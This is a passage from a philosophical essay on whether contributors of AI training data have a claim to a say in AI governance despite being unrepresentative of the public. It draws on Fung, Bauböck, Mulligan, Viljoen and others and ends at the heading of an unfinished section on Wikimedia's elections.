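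If "a claim to a say" means a reason to give someone some share in governance, the first premise is that contributing provides such a reason only if contributors also represent everyone affected. This seems plausible only to someone who already thinks that a say belongs to the people affected, so anyone else would have to hold it on their behalf. Contributors deny that view, so the premise begs the question. The conclusion could still be true, but the argument gives contributors no reason to accept it.

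The critic may have other reasons to think that contribution doesn't earn a share. Dahl and Walzer make serious arguments that ownership doesn't bring a right to govern, but these arguments don't rely on representativeness and would apply equally to contributors who matched the public perfectly. Asking a critic about such contributors is one way to find out what she objects to. If she would still deny them a share, she has a reason other than unrepresentativeness, and surveys of Wikipedia's editors are irrelevant to it.

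### Authority to decide for everyone

If the twelve couples wanted all nine seats, their age would be a much stronger objection. They would then decide whether teenagers could hold dances, with no teenager or parent taking part. The first premise is plausible as a condition on deciding alone for everyone.

The objection is most plausible when "represents" means acting with people's authority. A parliament full of lawyers can make laws for a country with few lawyers because the voters chose it. Resemblance without authority is much less useful. Pellegrino (2018), in *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy*, imagines a scientist called Jack who uses a device to make a man want an ice cream. The man might have wanted one anyway, but Pellegrino thinks the man may still be unfree, because Jack's will was among the causes of his decision. Similarly, 1,000 contributors who matched the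 public in every respect, and chose exactly what the public would have chosen, would still have imposed their choice on a million people who had not elected them. So the objection succeeds against a claim to sole authority.

But few contributors make that claim. Their organisations mostly ask for payment and control over their own work, or at most for some part in governance.

A critic equivocates if she wins agreement to the premise by talking about sole authority and then concludes that contributors have no reason for any share. With both meanings written out, her argument is:

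1. A group may decide alone for everyone only if it represents them.
2. Contributors do not represent everyone.
3. So contributors have no reason for any share in the decision.

The premises show only that contributors may not decide alone, not that they have no claim to a say. By the same reasoning, the residents of one street would have no claim to speak when the council discusses their street, because they may not set the whole city's budget.

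Not every critic makes this mistake. Critics often object that contributors have no right to decide for everyone else, which is correct. Using that objection to refuse a request for two seats out of nine is an equivocation.

A share of the seats can also give contributors partial control. Suppose a council has 12 seats and needs 8 votes to change anything. If contributors hold 4 seats, the other members can outvote them. If they hold 5 and vote together, they can veto any change. They still can't adopt a policy by themselves, but a critic could reasonably object that an unrepresentative group shouldn't be able to keep a bad policy in place for everybody else, even if it holds only a minority of seats.

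### Standing for human culture

Some enthusiasts might go further and argue that contributors are the right people to speak for human culture, because they made it and the models learned from it. The objection succeeds against this argument without begging the question, because these contributors do claim to represent people. Four fifths of Wikipedia's editors are men. The web contains very little Gujarati, and Gujarati speakers did not appoint Wikipedia's editors to act for them.

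None of the organisations whose demands appear above makes quite this claim, but it is easy to make without noticing. A novelist may start by objecting that a company used her book and end by saying that writers must protect humanity's stories. If a critic points out that most of humanity has never heard of her, she should give up the second claim, but she still has as much reason to complain about the use of her book.

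A claim to represent a smaller group can be true. A body that Māori speakers choose can represent them in decisions about recordings of their language, because it has their authority and its members resemble them. No group of contributors comes close to meeting either condition for "human culture".

### Being affected as a necessary condition

A critic can avoid both begging the question and equivocating by stating her principle openly. She holds that nothing except being affected by a decision gives anyone a claim to a say in it, and that people who want a say on any other basis must be acting for those affected. Contributors don't represent the people affected, so having contributed gives them no claim. This argument is valid, so contributors have to dispute its first premise, which they can do because the critic has stated it.

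This version of the objection barely depends on representativeness. If being affected is the only ground for a say, then having contributed isn't a ground, even if the contributors are perfectly representative. The argument also excludes few contributors apart from those like Petra, whom the model no longer affects, because most contributors use AI models or live among people who do.

The political scientist Fung (2013) states a principle of this kind for organisations, including private companies, in *The Principle of Affected Interests*. He argues that people should be able to influence an organisation "if and only if" its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. He restricts the principle to organisations partly to answer Nozick's example of the woman with four suitors, since she isn't an organisation. He counts a company's workers, shareholders and customers among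 the people it regularly affects. An illustrator whose income depends on what an AI company does would probably qualify too, but Jimmy, with his 27 cat photographs, probably wouldn't.

Most of Fung's reasons support the "if", because he wants to show that people need influence over companies, charities and foreign governments as well as their own state. The "only if" fits less well with one of his own examples. Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeijken asked the leaders of international charities who they should answer to, and the leaders named donors, board members, the people they help, host governments, staff and the general public. Fung calls this list consistent with the affected-interests principle. But a charity that runs clinics abroad doesn't regularly or deeply affect the important interests of someone who sends it £10 a month, and the natural reason to answer to her is that she gave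 it money.

When the researchers asked to whom the charities actually answered, the leaders said mainly donors and board members. The people the charities helped had little hold over them. Donors to such a charity are an extremely poor sample of its patients, and it would be wrong for them to run the clinics without hearing from any. It doesn't follow that the charity owes the donors no account of what it did with their money. (Being owed an account is less than having a vote, so the example shows only that contribution can ground some claims on an organisation.)

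### A member's claim and the make-up of a body

The people a decision affects don't need to be typical to have a claim either. Suppose a government office uses a model to sort applications for housing benefit, and the model rejects people who live on boats because they have no street address. There may be only a few thousand of them, and they are unlike the average applicant. Nobody would tell them they are too unusual to have a say, and the designers probably overlooked them because they are unusual.

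If only typical people had a claim to a say, the affected-interests principle would exclude the minorities it ought to help most. Defenders of the principle therefore can't dismiss contributors' claims just because the contributors are unrepresentative. They need another reason, such as that contributing doesn't give someone a claim to a say.

Unrepresentativeness is a fault in the make-up of a deciding body. Suppose contributors fill a council of 20, and 14 of them come from Group A. The council is lopsided, but that doesn't make any one member's claim defective. If 80 people drawn at random from the rest of the affected public join, and about 12 of them belong to Group A, the group's share of the seats falls from 70% to about 26%. The council becomes much more like the public without anyone leaving. A council of affected people can have the same fault, for example if only those with free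 afternoons attend its meetings.

A council can honour every contributor's claim without being lopsided, because a claim to some share of the votes doesn't settle how large that share should be. A critic could object that a body is made up of its members, so honouring every contributor's good claim will make the council lopsided. But when the original 20 members each went from a twentieth of the votes to a hundredth, they lost power without having their claims rejected.

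### Whether each added voice weakens the others

The newcomers gained power at the original members' expense, and the same would happen if contributors joined a council that the public had elected. So the critic can reply that a contributor's claim always affects other people, because each person added to a group that shares power reduces the influence of the rest.

The size of the effect depends on the voting rule. In the earlier example, 54% of contributors wanted the model to give verdicts on contested moral questions, compared with 43% of everyone else. If the 1,000 contributors join the million other people with one vote each, support for verdicts rises from 43% to about 43.01%. If the rules instead give contributors a fraction *s* of the total voting power, support is

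0.54*s* + 0.43(1 − *s*) = 0.43 + 0.11*s*

This exceeds one half only when *s* is above about 0.64. So contributors could hold 60% of the voting power without reversing the result if they voted as individuals. If they all voted for verdicts, about 12% would be enough to reverse it. Dilution is therefore a minor worry when contributors disagree among themselves, but it becomes much larger when they vote together, as they might on their own fee.

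Losing voting power doesn't wrong anybody if the new voters have a good claim to vote. When women won the vote, each man's share of the electorate fell by about half, but this was no argument for excluding women. The same applies to contributors if they have a claim, and if they lack one, they shouldn't vote even if they are too few for anyone to notice. So the critic has to show that contributors lack a claim before she can complain of dilution.

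In *Democratic inclusion*, the political theorist Bauböck (2018) gives a better reason to worry about added voters. Many European states let citizenship pass down without limit through generations born abroad, and in most democracies citizens can vote wherever they live. Bauböck argues that counting the votes of people with no real stake in the country infringes its members' right to govern themselves. A contributor who no longer has anything to do with a model might seem comparable to an emigrant's great-grandchild, except that she did the work herself. The two sides disagree about whether that work gives her a lasting connection to the model.

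Dilution is also a problem for the affected-interests principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, considers the complaint that including everyone affected in a decision shrinks each person's say almost to nothing. He answers that separate bodies could handle separate issues, and that only people's essential interests should count. Both suggestions would help contributors at least as much as they would help the public, because a body that dealt only with licensing would be small and authors would have a great deal at stake in its decisions.

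Votes are also easier to dilute than other kinds of say. If a council hears from ten more illustrators before it votes, the members of the public get less of its attention but keep their votes. Fung also includes indirect influence, using wages as his example. Workers can bargain with their employer or vote for politicians who raise the minimum wage. They can also benefit from a welfare system that lets them turn down bad jobs, or from local customs that favour workers. By analogy, a law that let authors refuse would give them influence over an AI company without taking a seat from anyone.

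### Two decisions about a textbook

Suppose 30 historians each write a chapter of a school textbook, and 22 of them teach at two universities in the capital. The publisher wants to cut four pages about a famine from one chapter. The education ministry is considering making the book compulsory for every 14-year-old in the country.

The woman who wrote the famine chapter has a strong claim to a say over the cut, because she did the research and the chapter carries her name. If the publisher told her she had no right to object because most of the authors live in the capital, she would rightly think that where they live is irrelevant to her claim. A parent who dislikes the chapter can complain, but he can't rewrite it and leave her name on it.

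The authors have no such authority over the compulsory curriculum. They did more for the book than anyone else, but the curriculum decision determines what other people's children must learn. If the ministry let the 30 of them decide, a parent from a distant province could fairly object that historians from the capital were deciding for everyone. The authors may still have something useful to tell the ministry about the book, and they can vote for the government like other citizens.

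Being affected by a decision doesn't settle who gets to vote on it. Bauböck points out that a referendum on a school curriculum would give elderly people without children the same vote as parents, and would give none to the children, whom it affects most. He accepts that votes and interests don't coincide here. In his view, citizens vote because they are members of a political community, while affected people have a claim to have their interests considered.

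The two textbook decisions can conflict. If the ministry makes the book compulsory and the author can still forbid any change to her chapter, she controls what every 14-year-old reads about the famine. The obvious solution is to let her withdraw the chapter and let the ministry commission another. She would keep a veto over the use of her own work but have no say over what replaces it.

In AI, licensing decisions are like the edits, and decisions about a model's behaviour are like the curriculum. A novelist could keep her book out of training without gaining any right to determine what the model says about the book's subject. But the comparison fails once training is over, because the publisher can remove a chapter and leave the rest of the book unchanged, whereas a developer can't readily find and remove the novel's effects on a trained model. So an author's veto is much easier to respect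 before training than afterwards.

### "The Right to AI"

People who want the public to have more power over AI can also confuse the two grounds. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", which would entitle people to help govern AI systems as well as use them. They compare it with the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape their city together rather than leave it to experts and markets.

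Mushkani and colleagues give this right to every individual and community that AI affects. They support it with four arguments, which they call distinct but overlapping. One is that democratic decisions should include the people they affect. Two others concern justice for marginalised groups and people's ability to form their own views. The last concerns data, which people create together but a few organisations control. Mushkani and colleagues conclude that data "is socially produced and thus merits communal oversight".

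A conclusion can have several arguments behind it, but these arguments don't all support the same people. Suppose workers in Nairobi label the scans for a model that only hospitals in Ohio use. The argument about data production favours the workers, while the right as Mushkani and colleagues first state it belongs to the patients. They summarise their case in three steps, none of which relies on the workers' labour: AI is becoming infrastructure, people have a right to help govern infrastructure that affects their lives, and so people have a right to AI.

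The arguments also support different powers. Mushkani and colleagues use the production of data to justify local data trusts, which would manage data for the people it came from, and boards to oversee what goes into datasets. They use democratic legitimacy to justify a right to deliberate not only on the use of data but also on a system's objectives and on remedies when it goes wrong. In the most ambitious version of the right, communities would define a model's objectives, ethical limits and performance measures. The fact that people produced the data is a fairly good reason for the trusts and boards, but it doesn't show that those people should set a hospital model's objectives.

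The confusion can hurt contributors too. If data is socially produced and the community should own it, as Mushkani and colleagues propose, then a novelist's book might belong partly to people who only read it or who use a model trained on it. She would then have one vote on its use, rather than the veto that a campaigner for individual consent would give her. Mushkani and colleagues want institutions that reconcile intellectual property with communal stewardship, but designing one requires deciding how far the community's claim limits hers.

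The two grounds are easiest to confuse when the same people satisfy both. In one of Mushkani and colleagues' nine case studies, members of the Māori community annotate Māori-language data and also have the most to gain or lose from the technology. In another, speakers of African languages helped build translation datasets covering more than 30 languages, and outsiders later repackaged some of this work for sale. The speakers could object both as contributors and as people who needed the translations. They would have to say which ground they were relying on only if, for example, the datasets went into a product for people who speak none of those languages.

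A third case study, WeBuildAI, shows how people with different grounds for a say can serve on the same body without confusing those grounds. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm to decide where donations should go. In tests on past data, it directed more donations to poorer areas than the staff had. The donors took part although they were nothing like the recipients, but they would have been a poor choice to design the algorithm alone.

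### Different grounds for different claims

If authors can have the stronger claim over edits and citizens over the curriculum, perhaps there is no single ground for having a say. Bauböck defends a view of this kind for states. He argues that three principles are "not rivals but friends", because each supports a different claim:

| Ground | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A decision affects one's interests | Having those interests represented when others decide |
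| One is subject to a government | Equal protection of one's rights, and a right to contest its decisions |
| One's freedom and well-being depend on a community's governing itself | Citizenship |

Bauböck compares theorists who defend only one principle to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. To show that the claims aren't interchangeable, he imagines a government, appointed by a wise monarch, that listens to everyone its policies affect and protects everyone's rights. Its people would have most of what they could want except the power to choose their government. Similarly, an AI company that consulted authors generously would still not have given them a vote.

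Bauböck also suggests a way to combine groups of very different sizes. If two countries vote on a nuclear power station near their border, a joint majority would let the larger country decide for both, so he would require a majority in each. The licence fee could likewise require a majority of the 1,000 contributors and a majority of the million other people, so that neither group could impose a fee on the other. The two groups might never agree, in which case the company would remain without a licence.

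This kind of pluralism doesn't automatically help contributors, because contribution is not one of Bauböck's three grounds. He insists that the list is short, since otherwise anyone could add to it. He notes, though, that a church admits members partly for what they contribute to the congregation, and a sports club for their skills or willingness to share its costs. In his view, a claim to join an association must fit the association's purpose, and the purpose of democratic inclusion is to make political power legitimate. Artists who train a model together and govern it themselves are rather like the club, so contribution seems a natural basis for membership. A company whose model helps decide who gets housing is more like a government, so contribution seems much less relevant.

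Fung is a pluralist about democracy in general. He thinks the principle of affected interests can work together with popular sovereignty, the principle that citizens govern themselves as equals through their state. But he applies his "if and only if" to organisations, so neither of his grounds gives a contributor a say in a company that doesn't much affect her. Warren similarly says that the affected-interests principle doesn't replace membership. Citizens have some entitlements equally, such as the vote, and others according to need, such as schooling for children and treatment for people with cancer. A contributors' advocate can likewise hold that there is more than one ground for a say, but she has to argue separately that contribution is one of them.

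Someone who prefers a single principle could answer that contribution isn't a separate ground for having a say. Authors have an interest in controlling their books, so they should have a say in licensing decisions because those decisions affect them. Bauböck discusses a similar attempt, which he associates with Goodin, to turn his other two principles into special cases of affected interests. He accepts that it is logically coherent but thinks it hides real differences between the claims. It would hide a difference in the case of AI too. A novelist might have sold so many books that neither the fee nor the model makes any difference to her life. If her claim depended on her stake, she would have almost no claim, but most people would still think that a company should ask before using her novel. To explain this, the defender of a single principle would have to say that the use of her novel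 affects her important interests even though her life goes no worse, which comes close to using "affected" to mean "entitled".

Pellegrino criticises Bauböck's pluralism for a different reason. He argues that it assumes a democratic people must have boundaries, and that Bauböck defends this assumption poorly. Bauböck thinks that democracy would be pointless if everyone agreed, and that territorial borders help to keep disagreement inside a state. Pellegrino replies that ancient Greek cities were fairly homogeneous and still had something like democracy, and he uses the story of Jack and the ice cream to argue that people need a say even when they agree. If he is right, it is harder to justify reserving votes for members of a bounded community and offering outsiders only a hearing. But the distinction between contributing and being affected doesn't depend on borders. Even if the whole world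 were one state, it would still matter whether a company had used the novelist's book.

A more practical difficulty is that pluralists have no agreed way to settle conflicts between grounds. Bauböck admits that his principles create tensions that theory alone can't resolve. Whether a model may imitate a living painter is both a licensing decision and a behaviour decision, so her claim as a contributor competes with the claims of millions of users. A pluralist can say that both claims count, but a single principle with weighted votes would at least produce a decision. The painter may reasonably prefer the pluralist's uncertainty, since that decision would depend on weights that nobody knows how to measure. To offer her more than uncertainty, pluralists will have to say when other claims outweigh a contributor's, and they haven't yet done so for most AI decisions.

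## Versions of the objection that contributors must answer

A critic can challenge contributors' claim to a say without relying on the affected-interests principle. Even if she grants, as Dahl and Walzer would not, that contributing can earn people a share in decisions, she can argue that the chance to contribute was distributed unfairly, that the contributors on record are only some of the people who did the work, or that the data has already given contributors enough influence. She can also argue that a contributor's permission settles very little, because data from one person reveals things about others.

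### Unequal chances to contribute

A school lets only boys enter its story competition, and Tom wins. His story may be excellent, but he would have a better claim to the prize if the school had let the girls enter. A critic can say something similar about contributors:

1. People deserve a reward for what they did only if others had a fair chance to do it too.
2. Many people had no fair chance to publish books, edit an encyclopedia or go online.
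3. So the people who did contribute don't deserve a say for it.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan supports something close to the first premise. Although he and Brouwer argued that luck doesn't cancel desert, he treats unequal opportunity separately. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), he says that the fastest runner normally deserves the medal, but if someone hobbled the others before the start, the winner's claim is "weakened, if not nullified". He repeats the point in Stone Center's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026), saying that a just race needs both an equal starting line and a medal for whoever finishes first.

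Mulligan's reason is that people can deserve things only for facts about themselves. He imagines Daisy and Myrtle competing for a place at Yale. Daisy is the better applicant because her rich parents sent her to an elite school, so part of her merit belongs to her parents and can't count toward her claim. By the same reasoning, a novelist whose family supported her for five years while she wrote deserves somewhat less for her novel than its quality suggests.

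Mulligan doesn't think that unequal opportunity leaves a winner deserving nothing. No society will ever make opportunities perfectly equal, so if any inequality cancelled desert, nobody could deserve anything. He thinks that someone who starts at a disadvantage and succeeds through extra effort certainly deserves what she wins. But elsewhere he says that even a disadvantaged runner who wins has a weaker claim, since another disadvantaged runner might have beaten him in a fair race. The two remarks are consistent if desert comes in degrees. In that case the first premise is too strong, and unequal chances reduce what contributors deserve without cancelling it.

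The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti sets a similar condition, as Hirose explains in *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, a review of her 2004 book of the same name. Anyone who defends unequal incomes as deserved must show, among other things, that the inequalities in desert don't reflect unfair opportunity. Olsaretti thinks that rewards for productive contribution fail this test in a free market because people's productivity depends so much on talent and luck. If she is right, fair access to publishing wouldn't be enough to justify the rewards, since some people would still have more talent for writing than others. But her argument is about inequality, so it is a stronger reason to question why a successful illustrator should get so much more than someone who never had the chance to draw than it is to give the illustrator nothing, particularly if the company then keeps the money.

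The evidence for the second premise is strong in some respects and weak in others. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 6 billion people use the internet and 2.2 billion don't (ITU, 2025). According to TelecomLead's *Global Internet Use in 2025*, which summarises the agency's report, 94% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 23% in low-income countries. In cities 85% of people are online, compared with 58% in the countryside. People don't choose where they are born, so these gaps are good evidence of unequal chances. They probably also explain much of the shortage of web pages from poor countries.

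Gaps in internet access explain much less about the shortage of women. The same summary puts 77% of men and 71% of women online, and ITU reports a lack of progress in closing this gap. If half of humanity is male, men make up about 52% of internet users, but they are about 80% of Wikipedia's editors. Most of that difference must come from something other than access. Women may have less free time, other editors may treat them badly, or fewer women may want to edit. A difference in interest needn't involve any unfairness.

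There is some evidence of unfair treatment inside Wikipedia. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites earlier studies that found editors propose articles about women for deletion more often than articles about men. The women in these articles are not contributors, but their biographers are, and a newcomer whose first article is deleted may not write a second. However, a higher rate of proposals doesn't prove that editors are biased. Newspapers may have written less about the women, leaving their biographers with fewer sources to cite. In that case, the unfairness would come from the press rather than from Wikipedia.

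So far the argument is about desert. Suppose the local newspaper prints Tom's story without asking him. He can complain, and it would be strange for the newspaper to reply that the school had kept the girls out of the competition, because the story is still his even though the competition was unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Nozick judges each holding by its own history, so on his theory unequal opportunity matters only when an unjust step helped to produce it. Likewise, an AI company can't excuse taking a novelist's book by pointing out that 2.2 billion people lack internet access.

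Nozick's principle of rectification supports the critic a little more. It requires moving holdings towards what they would have been without the injustice. Suppose a colonial government banned printing in a local language. Without the ban, people would have written books in that language, and some readers would have bought them instead of an English novelist's. Repair might therefore cost the novelist some income, even though she had nothing to do with the ban, but her book would be no less hers.

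Nobody can work out which books the ban prevented, or pay authors who are dead. Nozick asked how far back one must go in correcting past injustices, and suggested that a rough rule in favour of the worst-off might be the best substitute when the details are lost. For AI, a rough remedy could be a fund for writing in languages with very few web pages. If contributors sit on a council, the council could also reserve seats for people whom the same injustice kept from contributing.

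Contributors can therefore reply that exclusion should be remedied but doesn't cancel what other people did. This reply works for Tom and the novelist. It is much less convincing from an encyclopedia editor who wants a vote because he helped write the encyclopedia, but who did some of the excluding himself by spending years getting sound articles about women deleted.

The reply is also weaker for council seats than for money. Mulligan points out that disputes over who deserves a job depend on comparisons, because jobs are scarce. Licence fees depend less on comparisons, since the company can pay the novelist without taking anything from a woman who never got online. But if a council has 20 seats and only contributors may hold them, the woman who had no chance to contribute has no chance of a seat either. Unequal chances should therefore weaken contributors' claim to seats but leave their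 right to refuse the use of their own work roughly unchanged.

For some contributors, unequal chances strengthen the claim. In Olsaretti's view, a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Hirose describes a worker who must take a badly paid and dangerous job or starve. The employer may have violated none of the worker's rights, but the worker still hasn't chosen the job voluntarily. Suppose Petra started rating answers because she would otherwise have gone hungry. If she later says that the company owes her more, the fact that she agreed to the wage is a weak reply.

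### Contributors whom no dataset credits

In 1978 a folklorist spends a summer recording an old woman's stories, which he publishes under his own name. Decades later, a company trains a model on the book. The company's records, if it keeps any, list the folklorist but not the old woman, who told the stories for fifty years, or the aunt who taught her half of them.

The critic can use this invented case to argue against the contributors from their own principle. If contributing earns people a say, it earns one for everyone who contributed. The people named on books and articles are an unrepresentative sample of those who made the material, so they can't keep the say for themselves.

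The law often does not protect such people. *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024) studies six kinds of data that several people or organisations produce together, ranging from the volunteer map OpenStreetMap to data from BMW cars owned by the rental company Europcar. It finds that the people involved have various rights under intellectual property, data and labour law, but that significant gaps remain, including in the rights of "communities and collectives". A village that preserved a set of stories for two centuries may have no right that a court would recognise.

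The obvious reply is that a claim doesn't disappear when somebody else has one too. If two people carry a piano upstairs and the owner thanks only one, the other should be thanked as well. The folklorist did record, translate and arrange the stories, and he can ask for something in return.

Permission is harder to divide. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a rolling pin that rolls downhill into a neighbour's kitchen, where the neighbour takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has behaved badly, but most people would say the pin still belongs to its first owner. A folklorist who honestly believed the stories were common property may be in the neighbour's position, and then he can't give the company a permission he never had. Goetze's argument, which treats stories as common materials that anyone may work on, would clear him. But some communities regard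 certain stories as theirs to control and would dispute that assumption.

Unpaid help within a household is easier to deal with. A novelist's husband who reads every draft and looks after the children may have made the novel possible. But his claim is mainly on her, and they can divide a licence fee between them without the company knowing. The old woman's family can't easily arrange a share if the folklorist has died and a publisher collects the fees.

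Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, extend the credit to nearly everyone. Their "digital commons" is humanity's intellectual and cultural contributions in digital form, which they call "the product of humanity's cumulative efforts". They complain that a few companies collect the profits while the public suffers harms such as unemployment and a web full of machine-written falsehoods.

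Chan and colleagues propose a public data trust. A board of trustees would gather text and pictures from the web, along with ratings from annotators, and hold all of it on the public's behalf. Commercial developers would pay for it with a percentage of their revenue. The trust would have bargaining power only if developers didn't collect the same data themselves, so they suggest ways to check. For example, the trust could add secret pairs of questions and answers to the data, which a model would reproduce only if a developer had trained it on that data. They leave a reliable version of this to future research. The trustees would represent a wide range of perspectives in society and report regularly to the legislature, but the proposal doesn't give people votes for being contributors.

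If humanity made the training data, being a contributor no longer distinguishes a novelist from her readers. In the council example, the million other people would also count as contributors, and with one vote each they would outvote the original 1,000 even on the licence fee. Even if votes were proportional to contribution and each of the 1,000 had contributed a thousand times as much as each of the others, the 1,000 would hold only half the votes, because the million would have contributed just as much in total.

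Chan and colleagues keep some special claims. They want part of the revenue from an image model trained on artists' work to go to an artists' fund, citing a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs that supports musicians and other artists. They would also let people on some art sites and forums choose whether their work goes into the trust. However, the fund's grants would help artists to keep working, and that is as much a reason to support the next generation as to support the people whose pictures are already in the model.

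Chan and colleagues' argument fits awkwardly with the institution they propose. Humanity produced the commons, but the trust would be national, probably American or British, and the royalties would go to national funds. They have a practical reason, since only a state has the authority to make the trust work. But a Kenyan novelist who helped make the commons might still wonder why her share should support British illustrators.

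Extending credit to everyone also doesn't make a claim based on contribution the same as one based on the affected-interests principle. A baby born today will grow up with models trained on the commons, though she has added nothing to it.

A novelist writes in a language that millions of people shaped, using plots that are older than printing. That is a good reason to deny that she deserves all the value the company gets from her book, but she still wrote it, and she can object if the company used it without asking. Most of her claim therefore survives, though she has to share it with people whom no dataset lists. Similarly, if the members of a contributors' council hold seats because they made the data, they have no good answer when the old woman's village asks for a seat.

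### Influence through the data and again through a vote

A model learns from what contributors wrote, so it may already lean towards what they think. The critic can say that contributors have had their say, and that a vote would give them another. For this to be right, several things would have to be true:

1. Contributors' values differ from other people's.
2. The difference reaches the finished model through the data.
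3. Contributors would vote in the same direction on the same question.
4. Influence through data is the kind of influence that should count against someone's votes.

The first is likely for some groups of contributors. The second is less certain, because developers' later training can weaken or reverse what a model absorbs from its training text. The third fails for licensing decisions, because a model's picking up novelists' opinions about religion does not affect the fee novelists get.

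For behaviour decisions, a simple calculation helps. Suppose contributors would on average like the model to give its own verdict on 60 out of 100 contested moral questions, while everyone else would like it to do so on 40. The data pulls the model towards 60. The council pulls it towards a target that is the average of what its voters want. If contributors hold a fraction *s* of the votes, the target is 40 + 20*s*, and the finished model gives

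verdicts = λ × 60 + (1 − λ) × (40 + 20*s*)

Here λ is the data's share of the total influence, from 0 to 1.

| Data's share of the influence (λ) | Verdicts if contributors have no votes | Verdicts if contributors have 20% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 52 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

The middle row has two tilts, as the critic says, but the data accounts for ten of the twelve extra verdicts and would do so even if no contributor could vote. The vote adds 20 × (1 − λ) × *s*, which shrinks as the data's influence grows. So the better the evidence that data dominates a model's behaviour, the less difference it makes whether contributors also vote. Real models don't average their influences this neatly, and a council that only chose between "more" and "fewer" would behave differently. Still, the calculation suggests a critic who dislikes the tilt should mostly worry about the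 data.

She also has better remedies than excluding contributors. Other voters who knew about the tilt could compensate for it. In the middle row, if they held all the votes and set a target of 20 instead of 40, the model would give the 40 verdicts they wanted. The company could also retrain the model.

The fourth condition is moral. Chan and colleagues observe that withholding a few data points would probably not significantly affect a model's performance. They are discussing bargaining power, but it seems likely that one author usually has very little effect on a model's values too. The critic can fairly answer that one vote in a million also has very little effect.

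It matters more that most authors didn't choose this influence. Someone who posted recipes in 2009 wasn't trying to affect how a chatbot discusses euthanasia in 2026. Even people who influence others deliberately don't normally lose their votes. A teacher may shape the opinions of a thousand pupils over her career. Nobody thinks the state should take away her vote to compensate, but nobody gives her a second one for teaching either. Double influence is therefore a poor reason to deny contributors the vote that everyone else has, but a fairly good reason to refuse them extra votes on a model's behaviour, at least where researchers can show that their writing has already tilted the model.

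This argument applies more strongly to annotators than to authors, because a rating already expresses a preference about how the model should answer. If Petra rated answers about moral questions according to her own taste, and the company trained the model on her ratings, then a vote on the same questions would repeat what she had already done. But in practice, the ratings partly reflect the company's instructions.

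A few people may deliberately influence a model far more than their numbers would suggest. According to Chan and colleagues, someone who alters 0.01% of a set of captioned pictures can make a model attach a caption of her choice to a particular picture. This is far from changing the model's values, but it shows that the size of a contribution is a poor guide to its influence. A saboteur would also have trouble arguing that her influence entitles her to a vote.

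### Data that reveals things about other people

When a woman sends her saliva to a genetic testing company, the company also learns something about her brother, who hasn't agreed to this even if she read the terms carefully and accepted them. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen uses genetic testing to argue that individual consent is the wrong basis for governing data about people. Viljoen writes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, "I cannot consent on behalf of another", yet in the digital economy people in effect do this all the time.

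Viljoen distinguishes two relations that data creates. A vertical relation, the kind that contracts and privacy law mostly deal with, connects a person to the company that collects her data. A horizontal relation connects her to people who share some feature with her. Viljoen describes herself as a woman, a millennial and a cat lover who lets her phone battery die. A company that learns these things about her can use them to profile and influence other people like her. She thinks companies collect the data mainly to make such inferences about others.

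In the example of the council, 700 of the 1,000 contributors belong to Group A. Suppose members of Group A favour certain turns of phrase, and the model learns from the 700 to guess whether a writer is a member. An employer then uses the model to screen job applications and quietly rejects people the model places in Group A. All 700 contributors might have agreed to this use of their writing for a good fee, but they couldn't agree to it on behalf of the group's 150,000 other members.

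This argument doesn't need the affected-interests principle, because a rejected applicant doesn't have to claim a vote on anything. She only has to say that other people can't give up her rights for her. The argument also doesn't depend on contributors being a poor sample. If the 700 resembled the rest of Group A perfectly, they would have no more authority to act for it, and matters would be worse in this case because the model's guesses about everyone else would be more accurate.

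Viljoen concludes that whole populations should govern the production of data, ideally by democratic means. This goes further than her argument about consent, since a law against hiring discrimination could protect the applicant without giving her or anybody else a vote on the data. She gets from "contributors can't decide this for others" to "the population should decide it" by relying on a further principle, that data should help create equal relations between people instead of oppressive or exploitative ones. Many contributors would accept that principle, but they needn't accept that it leaves them no say over their own work.

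Contributors' best reply is that Viljoen's argument limits the scope of their claim. She is writing about data that describes people. A novel may reveal a little about the author's neighbours, but its value to a developer lies largely in the prose and the plot, which are the author's. An author who refuses to let a developer train on her novel isn't consenting to anything on anyone else's behalf. Her claim covers whether the developer may use her book and on what terms, but not what the developer, or an employer, may then do to other people with what the model has learned.

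Some contributions describe other people. A man who posts on a forum about his sister's depression wrote every word, but the post contains facts about her. Family photographs and many memoirs also contain facts about other people. In these cases, it seems reasonable to require the author's permission but not to treat it as sufficient.

Refusing can affect others too. Viljoen warns against treating all data collection as a kind of strip-mining, because governments may need data to look after vulnerable people, and she thinks the law may sometimes permit or even require its collection. If the few people who have recorded a rare dialect all withhold their recordings, speech software may keep failing to recognise what their neighbours say. A right to refuse is therefore easiest to defend for novels and paintings, and hardest for medical records or any data that others badly need.

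Viljoen also thinks that two familiar complaints about data, though partly true, don't cover the harm that one person's data can do to another. One complaint is that companies take a valuable resource without paying for it, which is close to what many contributors say. The other is that companies invade people's inner lives. Her example is Clearview AI, which uses pictures of faces to develop products for the police. Paying everyone in the pictures would answer the first complaint, but it wouldn't help a stranger whom the police wrongly stop because of the software. Likewise, paying all 700 contributors from Group A generously would not get the applicant the job.

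## How institutions that give contributors a vote deal with unrepresentativeness

Councils of contributors to AI models are still mostly hypothetical, but other institutions have let contributors vote for years. Wikipedia's editors help choose the trustees of the foundation that hosts it, and songwriters vote on how their collecting societies divide royalties. Neither group is a representative sample of the public, and the rules and disputes over these votes show how people deal with that.

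### Wikimedia's elections

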